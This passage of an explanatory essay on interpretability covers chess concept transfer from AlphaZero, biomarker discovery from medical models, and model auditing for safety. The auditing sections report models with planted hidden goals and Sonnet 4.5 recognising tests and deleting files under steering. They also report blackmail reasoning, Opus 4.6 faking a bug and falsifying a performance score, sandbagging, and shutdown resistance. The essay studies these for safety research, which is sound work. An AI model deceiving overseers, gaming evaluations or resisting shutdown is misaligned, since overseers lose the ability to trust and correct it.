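The journal version gives these scores, without saying which player is which:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, and the journal version report the fourth player's second score differently, though the difference hardly matters. The preprint gives 44%, which corresponds to 7 of 16 puzzles. The journal's table lists 15 puzzles for that score but still gives a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits the preprint's figure.

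The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and did worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because the usual formula gives at least 0.3 for eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles. The gain is then less than three standard errors from zero, which is respectable for such a small sample but much less decisive than the published figure implies.

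What the players learned is less clear. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, prompting Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. In one continuation, White can then sacrifice the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

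The Lichess article questions whether the grandmaster lacked a concept here. It argues that humans often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject it because they miss a critical move several turns later. On this view, AlphaZero's advantage is better calculation. The objection is plausible for individual puzzles, but it does not explain the improvement, since people don't become much better at calculation by looking at a dozen solutions.

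Priming could explain the result, since the players may have begun to look for strange moves after seeing a run of strange answers. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that players at this level look for non-obvious ideas all the time. A control group would have addressed it better. Half the players could have studied AlphaZero's continuations for random positions from its games, which was the control used for the student networks. This was perhaps impossible with four players of this rank, each of whom worked on different concepts.

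The study also counted a solution as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the improvement it measured was in predicting AlphaZero. AlphaZero's move is probably a good standard in these positions. But AlphaZero plays for the best result against perfect replies, and a human player may do better with a move that a tired opponent will find hard to answer.

Schut and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and that seems right. Very strong players quickly learned something from AlphaZero and used it on positions they had not seen. It is unclear whether they learned 13 separate concepts, or any one of them. The researchers concede that it may not be clear what the puzzles for one concept have in common. They could relate the concept behind the bishop move to known ones, such as control of space and recapturing material, but could not describe it satisfactorily.

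### New words and conversational teachers

Grandmasters could learn from a model through chess puzzles because they are practised at extracting ideas from examples. Most people who might want to learn from a model lack that practice, and most subjects have no equivalent puzzles.

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words. They compare the task to translating the Dutch *gezelligheid*, roughly a warm and sociable cosiness, into a language that has no equivalent. A paragraph can explain the idea, but repeating it each time would be tedious. A word can also combine with other words more easily than a paragraph can, as "house" does in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

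A new label also guards against wishful interpretation. OpenAI researchers found a single activation that correlated well with whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would rather write sentiment_M, to remind readers that the machine's concept probably differs from ours in ways nobody has worked out.

They made a first attempt with a language model, which starts by converting each word into a list of numbers, its embedding. The researchers added new words to the model's vocabulary and trained only the new embeddings, using examples of preferred and less preferred responses, while the model's own weights stayed fixed. One new word lets a user control the length of a response, another makes responses more varied, and a third, good_M, stands for the model's own notion of a good response. A person can study what the model rates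 highly by asking it for responses that are good_M.

Only good_M communicates a concept from the machine to people. The other two communicate human concepts to the machine, which is useful for control but teaches us nothing new. Hewitt and colleagues also accept that people can refer to a concept by name without understanding it.

A sceptic might reply that existing words are enough if combined well. Sines and cosines, for example, were enough to describe the small network that added numbers by rotation. Another objection is that the gap will close by itself as models improve, because the overlap M∩H has already grown quickly. Hewitt and colleagues expect the opposite. They argue that the overlap grew while models were catching up with people, but a model that surpasses people must do things they do not yet know how to do. This argument is persuasive about ability but less so about vocabulary,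 because a superhuman result can come from a method that is easy to state once someone has found it.

A second proposal is to have the model teach people. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the usual "inspective" methods, which open the black box, with a conversation over many turns. The model takes the initiative in explaining, and tracks what the user knows and where she is confused. The user in turn comes to understand the model better. In one imagined example, a version of AlphaZero that can talk would work out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then introduce a concept called super_chess_37 and build up to it with puzzles and questions. In another, a model trained on the whole history of a software project, including the failed experiments, could point the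 project's developers to patterns they had overlooked.

These examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiment. Kim and colleagues expect evaluation to be the main difficulty. The user's replies are part of the method, so two users will have different conversations and may come away with different explanations. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that such an interpretation is hard to reproduce or compare under controlled conditions, and that a fluent rationale may not reflect the computation behind the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model could write a summary report at the end for others to check. They also concede that their approach may be unsuitable for a deceptive model.

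The seriousness of the second criticism depends on what the user wants to learn. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 would still teach a child to add. A tutor for super_chess_37 could likewise teach well without accurately reporting its own activations, and one could test it by giving the student new positions, as Schut and colleagues did to test their puzzles. But the proposal is also meant to give users a better mental model of the machine. For that, the explanation must be true of the machine, and a conversation alone cannot establish that it is.

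### CT scans, blood tests and DNA

Chess is unusual in that a superhuman program can check the answers, whereas medical researchers have to wait and see what happens to patients. The most extensive attempt of this kind in medicine is *Glyph* (Holland, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which extracted possible markers of disease from three models, one for abdominal CT scans, one for radiologists' reports and one for laboratory tests. Each model turns a patient's data into an embedding. Sparse autoencoders trained on data from 14,652 patients decomposed the embeddings into 4,285 features.

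For each feature and each of 141 diagnoses, Holland and colleagues tested whether patients with more of the feature were more likely to receive the diagnosis one to four years after their scan. With 604,185 pairs to test, some would look significant by chance, so they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of pairs. This left 4,463 associations involving 397 features. The researchers then applied the same features, unchanged, to other patients. They found that 69.3% of the associations held up in a further group of 3,667 patients and 74.3% held up at an external site with 17,224. At a hospital site in another state, they could not test the laboratory features, but 54.7% of the remaining associations held up.

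Many of the associations were already known, such as the one between a feature for cirrhosis and liver cancer. Such rediscoveries belong in M∩H and are useful for showing that the method finds real associations. Others were misleading. Fluid in the abdomen also predicts liver disease, but cirrhosis causes fluid to accumulate, so a doctor may learn nothing extra from the fluid. After the researchers adjusted each association for age, sex, race, weight, smoking, alcohol and ten related features, 1,198 of the 4,463 remained. The fluid feature lost 54 of its 68 associations.

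The best candidate for M−H is a CT scan feature labelled I87. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature, and 52 of these associations remained after the adjustment. It often occurs in patients who have had their gallbladder removed, but neither this nor several liver conditions fully accounted for its predictions. Holland and colleagues think the model may have learned a visible sign of disease that medicine has not recognised.

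Nobody knows what I87 is, though. A hospital could run the model, measure the feature and treat a high value as a warning, but no radiologist could look for it on a scan. People can detect the feature without understanding it, much as Schut and colleagues had vectors they could not put into words. The associations also rest on diagnosis codes, which hospitals enter inconsistently, and on patients who had some reason to need an abdominal scan. Researchers can adjust only for causes they have measured, so unmeasured ones may explain some of the associations.

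A smaller study produced a finding that people can put into words. In *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire studied Pleiades, a Prima Mente model that can help detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The researchers expected the model to rely on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier studies had linked to the disease. Probes showed that it represented both methylation and fragment length, but the nine sparse autoencoder features that accounted for most of its success in classifying patients all tracked length.

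They then built a simple formula, without using Pleiades, from 11 measurements of fragment length that they chose using data from 81 people. On 25 people from a separate study, its AUROC was 0.78. AUROC is the probability that the formula ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so guessing scores 0.5. Formulas based on methylation or on the cells the DNA came from scored 0.55 and 0.54.

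With 25 people, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the ranking could change in a larger sample. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length may reflect blood collection or processing rather than the disease. The finding is therefore much less secure than those in *Glyph*. But it is the kind of finding a biologist can use, because she can measure fragment lengths in her own laboratory without running the model.

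Results from models of single cells are mixed. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes an algorithm concerning blood cell formation that was extracted from one such model, and presents it as the first competitive algorithm extracted from a foundation model by mechanistic interpretability. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) tests whether attention in these models shows which genes regulate which others, and finds that it mostly reflects which genes are active together. Two genes can be active together because a third controls both, so attention between them does not establish that one regulates the other.

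*From Observation to Insight* (2026) draws the general conclusion from this record that interpretability concerns "the *model*, not the *world*." A model may predict well by relying on a correlation, and an accurate account of how it works will then describe that correlation.

### Is it necessary to open the model?

Someone who mainly wants results may think this effort is unnecessary. If a model can write out a proof, mathematicians can check it line by line and learn from it without looking at the model's activations. Holland and colleagues note that models have sharply reduced the time and cost of finding promising candidates in protein folding and materials science. Laboratories can then test them. Even in the chess experiment, the grandmasters saw only positions and moves, which AlphaZero produces anyway.

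The objection is largely right about proofs. A proof contains the reasons for its conclusion, so a reader who follows it knows why the theorem is true. The theorem does not depend on how the model came up with the idea, though that might be interesting to learn.

A prediction contains no such reasons. Pleiades only estimates how likely it is that a given person has Alzheimer's, and however accurate its estimates became, a biologist could not learn from them alone to look at fragment length. She might have thought of it herself, since cancer researchers already study fragment lengths, but she could try many other things, and each takes time and money. Goodfire therefore describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", a way to decide what to test first. In chess, researchers used the vectors similarly, to pick a few dozen instructive positions out of AlphaZero's games.

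If this reply is right, the case for opening models depends on whether their internals suggest better hypotheses than researchers would get by other means. *Glyph* reports two relevant comparisons. In the first, an AI agent screened 342,647 medical papers and assembled 411 published markers for 21 diagnoses. The ten best features from the models held up in new patients 64.8% of the time, compared with 41.2% for the ten best published markers. In the second, Holland and colleagues used patients' existing diagnosis codes as predictors. At the larger external site, 63.9% of the codes' associations held up, compared with 74.3% for the models' features. The models' features did better in both comparisons, though only modestly better than the diagnosis codes.

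## How could understanding a model make it safer?

A developer may study a model's internal workings to find out whether it would do something harmful that never came up in testing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case for doing this in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay.

1. Developers grow models instead of designing them, so they cannot tell from the design what a model will do.
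2. Training may therefore produce a tendency to deceive people or seek power that nobody intended.
3. Tests of behaviour cannot rule out deception, because a deceptive model would behave well in the tests.
4. An inspection of the model's internals could reveal such a tendency even when its behaviour does not.
5. Models are gaining power faster than researchers are learning to inspect them.
6. So companies, researchers and governments should speed up interpretability and buy it time where they can.

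Amodei compares testing a model to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. You may learn something from how he answers, but nobody would rely on it.

The safety argument depends mostly on the claim about internals, which in 2025 was largely a forecast. Amodei hoped for an "MRI for AI", a scan that would very probably detect a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix what they found, and scan it again. He would "bet strongly" that, at the rate of progress at the time, interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

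That leaves a gap of at least three years by Amodei's own dates. He proposes export controls on chips, which he thinks could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and they could use part of that lead to work on interpretability. This would not close the gap, so the plan depends mainly on faster research. Anthropic therefore set a goal that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei adds that partial progress also helps, since every advance makes it a little easier to diagnose a model.

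Amodei also wants internal evidence because models' opacity makes it hard to tell how dangerous they are. Nobody can catch a model planning to deceive, so people must rely on theoretical arguments, which some find compelling and others laughable. He sympathises with both groups.

### Planting a goal and looking for it

Testing whether an inspection works requires a model with a known fault, so in 2025 Samuel Marks and his colleagues at Anthropic made one. They used artificial documents to teach a language model that reward models, which companies use in training to score a language model's answers, have certain fixed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or answers that recommend bottled water. The model learned to cater to these biases, and further training taught it to hide this.

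Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model, and three of them found it. There were two kinds of access: black-box access lets an auditor send inputs and read outputs, and white-box access also lets them examine the model's internals. Amodei reports that some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively, but this does not show whether they needed them. The same people cannot repeat the game to test this, because they now know the goal.

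One way round this is to replace the people with AI agents, which start afresh each time. Bricken and colleagues (2025) did this in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, using Marks and colleagues' model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *AuditBench* to 56 models, all versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours and was further trained not to admit it. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third is sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation comes up.

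The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses. A run succeeded if one of those guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most effective tools were black-box ones that used an extra model to write many varied prompts for the target, and the best of them succeeded in 58.0% of runs.

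White-box tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on the models trained more strongly not to confess. One tool, which steered the target model towards honesty, made results worse nearly everywhere, with a success rate of 22.3%. This was because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed the false leads.

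With chat alone, the investigator identified the bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs on one of the easier models. A sparse autoencoder raised this to eight by revealing features about regulation and criticism of government, which prompted the investigator to ask about AI policy. But two of the black-box tools raised it to 15. For the model that flattered Anthropic researchers, no white-box tool helped, whereas one black-box tool led to the answer in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

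The investigator agent was part of the problem. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of such clues. They tested only one base model in their main experiments.

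These results show that white-box access does not guarantee a better audit, but they may be only limited evidence against Amodei, whose worry is about a model that behaves well whenever someone might be checking. Every behaviour in the benchmark comes out in conversation if the auditor asks about the right thing, so black-box tools have a fair chance of finding it. For the related problem of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could, Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing game in which black-box access was not enough.

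### When a model recognises the test

Anthropic encountered a real case of this kind before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. It had been testing its models with honeypots, invented scenarios that give the model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model works as a company's assistant and has been sharing the company's techniques with students. It reads that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the files beforehand without leaving a record.

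Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, published with the model, reports that Sonnet 4.5 took a misaligned action, meaning one contrary to what its developers intend, in none of 100 such scenarios. Its predecessor, Sonnet 4, had done so in about 11%. But in more than 80% of cases the new model also wrote that the situation looked like a test. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model for deception, could not rule out that its own low figures were "at least partially driven" by the model's awareness that it was being evaluated.

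Anthropic's researchers looked for the cause inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder on its middle layer and used it to compare the model's activations with those of a snapshot from earlier in training. Features for fake or suspicious content, fictional entities and machine-generated text were among those whose activation on the misalignment tests had increased most. The researchers then collected 14 vectors that might represent the model recognising that it is being tested. Ten were autoencoder features. The other four were differences between the activations produced by contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

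The researchers steered the model away from each vector in turn and reran the 100 scenarios. Each time, the model mentioned tests significantly less often. Steering away from some vectors also made it misbehave. The highest rates were 8–9%, and most vectors gave 1–5% or zero. In the compliance scenario, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. As a control, the researchers steered along ten random features, scaled to the same length as the other features, and saw no misaligned actions, which suggests that the misbehaviour was not simply the result of disturbing the model.

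Other tests gave weaker results. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, steering raised the rate from zero to a few per cent, or a few trials at most, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the rate stayed at zero.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, says that the rate fell to 0% because Sonnet 4.5 was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass, and that steering revealed a rate of roughly 8%. The figures match Anthropic's, but the card supports a more cautious reading. Roughly 8% is the result for the most effective vectors on one set of tests, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave outside them. The card also doesn't find that the model was trying to pass. Anthropic notes that recognising a test might merely remind a model of its ethical principles, which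 would require no strategy.

Steering may also have impaired the model's reasoning, since in the compliance scenario it deleted the files without any of the usual deliberation. Or a vector may combine the ideas of a test and good conduct, so that removing one removes the other. Anthropic thinks this less likely, because the contrasting prompts don't mention good or bad behaviour. It also used the earlier snapshot to try to predict behaviour from the features without steering, and the predictions were better than chance but weak. Test recognition therefore seems to explain some of the improvement over Sonnet 4, though the new model still behaved at least about as well as Sonnet 4 with every vector Anthropic tried.

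In most of these scenarios, the model's output already included suspicions that it was being tested, so finding them didn't require a sparse autoencoder. Intervening on the model's internals let researchers weaken its recognition of the test, leave the scenario unchanged, and observe what it did. The intervention could also affect its behavior in cases where its output hadn't mentioned tests, as in the compliance scenario.

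### Words a model has not written

Those experiments relied on vectors that someone had guessed might matter. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a more open-ended technique, the Jacobian lens, which lists the words a model is disposed to say at a given point in its computation, whether or not it goes on to say them.

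Like the zebra score of Kim and colleagues, the lens is based on gradients. Let h be the activations at some layer while the model reads a text. A small change to h would alter the activations at the final layer, both at this point in the text and at later ones. The researchers calculate how strongly each part of h affects each part of the final layer, and average the results over a thousand texts to obtain a matrix J. The lens is then

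lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

Here norm is a rescaling step, and W is the model's table for turning final activations into a score for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the most probable words are the ones to read. The averaging separates the activations' general effect on what the model is likely to output from their effect in one particular text.

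Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Sonnet 4.5 in a well-known test scenario. The model, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As the model reads about the affair, before it has written anything, the lens lists words including "leverage" and "scandal". When it reads the announcement of the shutdown, "threat" and "survival" appear. But "fake" and "fictional" also appear early.

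The researchers then removed the directions for words of this last kind. Across 180 runs, the share in which the model described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13, or 7%. In most runs it still declined, reasoning that blackmail is wrong regardless of its situation. These results agree well with those in the system card, which came from a different technique.

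Other examples come from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, a model released in 2026. In one, the model failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" was on the list when it changed its plan, and "fake" when it wrote the word "add", before anything in its own text suggested deception. In another, it edited the file that recorded a system's performance score instead of improving the system. "Manipulation" was on the list while it typed the false figures.

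The lens also worked on the model that Marks and colleagues had given a hidden goal. Researchers applied it at the start of the model's answers to ordinary questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?" The words "reward" and "bias" consistently appeared among the lens's top 25 words at some layers. They never appeared in a version of the model without the hidden goal, and neither word appeared with an older, simpler lens.

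This is impressive, but Gurnee and colleagues knew which words to look for. An auditor who didn't know would see "reward" and "bias" among a couple of dozen other words, most of them as ordinary as "chat" and "assistant". She might notice them by comparing the two versions of the model, but with a new model she would have no version known to be free of the fault.

Another experiment suggests that this understanding could help improve models as well as inspect them. If a model reasons silently with words it might say later, training it to say different things should change that reasoning. The researchers trained a model to state certain ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in the same situations without an interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. The words "ethical" and "honest" now appeared in the lens, and removing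 the directions for those words undid most of the improvement.

### What a clean result is worth

If an audit tool finds a suspicious pattern in a model, researchers can investigate it with more prompts or by steering the model, and may confirm a fault. But if the tool finds nothing, the model may be sound or the tool may have missed a fault. How much a clean result should reassure anyone therefore depends on how often the audit catches existing faults.

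Let p be the share of models with a hidden fault and d the chance that the audit detects one, and suppose it never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model with a clean result is faulty all the same is then

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p, the chance of a fault before the audit, is 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration. On the hardest models in AuditBench, the tools' average success rate was 22.2%. If d, the chance that an audit catches a fault, is 22.2%, a clean audit lowers the chance of a fault only from 10% to 8.0%. If d is 58.0%, the best tool's overall success rate, a clean audit lowers it to 4.5%. An audit that caught 99% of faults would lower it to about 0.1%, which is closer to what people expect of a medical scan.

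Even these figures may overstate how well the tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than faults that arise in ordinary training, because the narrow training used to plant them leaves a small, readable trace. Nobody has measured d for the deception that Amodei fears.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a check of this kind on Anthropic's own audit. A person working with an automated agent examined three models that colleagues had trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. They identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither harmless model. This check is better than none, but an audit that catches only half of all saboteurs would still have a one in eight chance of catching all three. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to conceal what they were doing, so the result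 is weak evidence about models that would.

The other difficulty is that the tools cover little of a model. Amodei writes that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the share found would be 3% or less. The directions read by the Jacobian lens account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, after subtracting what random directions would explain. Much of the rest seems to be routine processing such as syntax. Still, Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that all scheming would pass through the part they can read, and they suggest that a sufficiently practised bad habit might bypass it.

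Positive findings also need careful interpretation. In the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "threatening" and "murder" just before the model's reply, yet without intervention the model never attempted blackmail. The words may reflect a plan the model considered or only the subject of the emails, just as a person reading about a crime has the crime in mind. To tell which, researchers need to intervene on the model or observe what it does next.

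### Release decisions and the 2027 goal

Evidence from model internals has so far affected how developers interpret their tests more than what they release. The Sonnet 4.5 card's discussion of internals ends with a call for more realistic tests and for white-box audits as a standard part of checks before release. Anthropic released the model, and the discussion includes no mention of a change to the release as a result of the findings. Gurnee and colleagues present their examples from the Opus 4.6 audit as case studies, not as reasons to release or withhold the model.

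Anthropic did change what it published for Claude Haiku 4.5. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the model's system card, in which the company declines to give full results for one set of misalignment tests because it does not trust those results. But its evidence was that the model kept writing that it was in a test. The company expected that the model also recognised tests without mentioning them, given how similar the scenarios were.

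Researchers have continued to look inside models. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of the system card for the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, lists white-box analyses of the model's internals alongside tests of its behaviour.

Interpretability cannot yet reliably detect most model problems, which is Anthropic's goal for 2027. Anthropic's own researchers call the Jacobian lens imperfect and incomplete, and the white-box tools in AuditBench performed worse than methods that need only the model's outputs. It will also be hard to tell whether the goal has been met, because Amodei's essay gives no figures for "reliably" or "most".

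Anthropic has set more precise goals in other areas. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap as a public list of specific goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal was to build a first-rate system for finding weaknesses in the company's own safeguards by 1 January 2027. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met this goal early. It had tested an automated system against outsiders who earned rewards for finding weaknesses, and the system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. A comparable goal for interpretability would be for auditors to find a stated share of a specified set of hidden faults.

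### One safeguard among several

Neel Nanda, who led the study of the small network that adds by rotation, now runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. He once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he said he no longer saw a way to understand them deeply and reliably before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level AI. He rejects the idea that interpreting a neural network is enough to make it trustworthy, because he thinks no branch of safety research can offer that much assurance. He would settle for detecting deceptive AI "mediumly reliably", which he thinks would be extremely useful, and then try to improve on that.

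Wiblin argues that even if researchers understood 90%, or even 99%, of what goes on in a model, the deception could be in the rest. A new model might also deceive in a way that looked different inside from anything they had studied. Nanda therefore favours what safety engineers call the Swiss cheese model, in which several layers of protection each have holes and an accident happens only if the holes line up.

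Three safeguards that each miss 30% of dangerous cases will together miss only 2.7% if their failures are independent, but still 30% if they all miss the same cases. A weak safeguard can therefore be worth having if it fails on different cases from the others. This may be the best reason to keep studying model internals despite the AuditBench results. A model that recognises when it is being tested can spoil every behavioural test at once, and Anthropic's steering experiment helped in that situation. Nanda's team notes in its essay that the researchers understood very little of what was happening in Sonnet 4.5, yet a vector from a single pair of prompts was enough to be useful.

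Another layer is to read the model's chain of thought. Nanda considers this remarkably convenient but fragile, and the chain of thought does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. His team used it to investigate reports that models resist being shut down. In the experiment, the researchers gave models mathematics problems to solve and warned them that they were about to be turned off. Some models interfered with the shutdown even when instructed to allow it. Their written reasoning suggested that they were confused and thought finishing the problems was the more important instruction. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown mattered more, the models stopped resisting.

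The team started with the simplest method, planning to try more elaborate ones only if it failed, and ended the project when it worked. Nanda still counts this as a safety result, because decision-makers will more readily believe a warning from people who have told them when an alarming demonstration was harmless. The result also partly answers Amodei's complaint that nobody can tell whether the danger is real, although the team reached it without inspecting the model's internals.

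In other cases, tests alone can miss a difference that matters. Researchers once altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then gave directions to the tower by way of Rome. Later work suggested that they had added the new fact so strongly that it overrode the old one, although they had seemed to replace one with the other. If someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model would answer Rome.

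Nanda thinks research on making models forget dangerous knowledge has the same problem, and that most of it suppresses the knowledge without removing it. Suppressed knowledge is much easier to recover, so a company that wants to publish a model's weights needs to know whether the knowledge has been removed or only suppressed. Tests of what the model knows might give the same results either way.

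## Do explanation methods report what the model does?

Suppose a model has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. When both inputs are 1, how much does each contribute to the output?

One way to find out is to delete each input in turn, by setting it to 0, and see how far the output drops. It doesn't drop, because the other input is still 1, so both inputs score 0. Another way is to compute Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Start with both inputs at 0 and switch them on one at a time. Whichever comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in one of the two possible orders, so its average contribution is (1 + 0)/2, or 0.5. With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

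φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)]

The sum runs over all n! orders, P is the set of inputs that come before i in a given order, and v gives the model's output when only the inputs in a set are present.

Both calculations are right, but they answer different questions. Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income or a guarantor, and she has both. If she wants to know whether she needs the guarantor, the deletion score of 0 is the right answer, because she would be approved without one. But that 0 would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model takes guarantors into account, and the other calculation's 0.5 would be more useful. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, use a similar case to argue against deletion. If two representations inside a language model do the same essential job and either is enough, deleting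 them one at a time makes both look worthless.

An explanation method may also report only part of what the model does. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes an image containing two patches, either of which is enough to produce the network's output. A method that searches for the smallest region that preserves the output tends to pick one patch and ignore the other. Most of the other methods tested credited both patches, but some may do so for the wrong reason, since a method that also credits a patch with no influence isn't dividing credit according to influence.

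Shapley values depend on what counts as an absent input. In the loan example, if the analyst represents absence by 1 instead of 0, removing an input changes nothing, so both values become 0. For a photograph, absence might mean a black pixel, a blurred one or one copied from another picture. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

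Some choices that affect an explanation are easy to miss, such as the order in which a network multiplies its inputs. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) considers a model that multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1. Shapley values give each input a third of the credit. Deep SHAP, a faster method that applies the Shapley calculation layer by layer, gives results that depend on the order of multiplication, even though the model computes the same function in any order. If the network multiplies the first two inputs together before bringing in the third, the third gets half the credit and the other two get a quarter each. If the network starts with the last two, the first input gets the half.

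*Explaining by Removing* (2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one framework. It favours Shapley values as the most complete summary of how a model works, but acknowledges that users can find them hard to interpret. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) criticises them much more strongly, constructing logical functions in which a relevant input has a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant input has a nonzero value.

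### Maps that ignore the model

Explanation methods can answer different questions about a model and all be faithful to it. But a saliency map is unfaithful if it would look the same whatever the network had learned. In 2018, researchers found that some popular methods produced such maps.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working back until nothing the network had learned was left. At each stage they compared the saliency map with the one from the trained network. They tested several networks, including Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

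The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed. This method computes gradients but discards the negative ones as it works back through the network, which gives crisp and attractive outlines. The maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines guided backpropagation with GradCAM, hardly changed either. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did those from GradCAM alone, which uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer.

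Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. Because of this multiplication, the bird in the picture was still visible in the map after much of the network had been randomised, so someone judging by eye would probably have accepted the map. But the signs of the scores were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

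In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation nevertheless marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, much as it did for a properly trained network. If a network were retrained on CT scans with randomly reassigned diagnoses and an explanation stayed the same, that explanation could not have been showing how the scans relate to the diagnoses. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

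Yona and Greenfeld (2021) gave a good reply to this result in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They pointed out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so an untrained network may respond to it too, and similar maps from the trained and untrained networks may both be correct. They built tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than an untrained one. In one task, each image combined two photographs, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the espresso. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for an untrained one.

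So guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, and calling it independent of the model was too strong. It still isn't safe to rely on for ordinary photographs, where its maps for a trained and a random network may be hard to tell apart. A user with only one map can't tell whether it depends on what the network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more broadly that the randomisation test may be too weak to choose between methods. A method that fails the test on a given task is no use for debugging that task, but passing shows only that the network makes some difference to the method's output.

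### What practitioners do when explanations conflict

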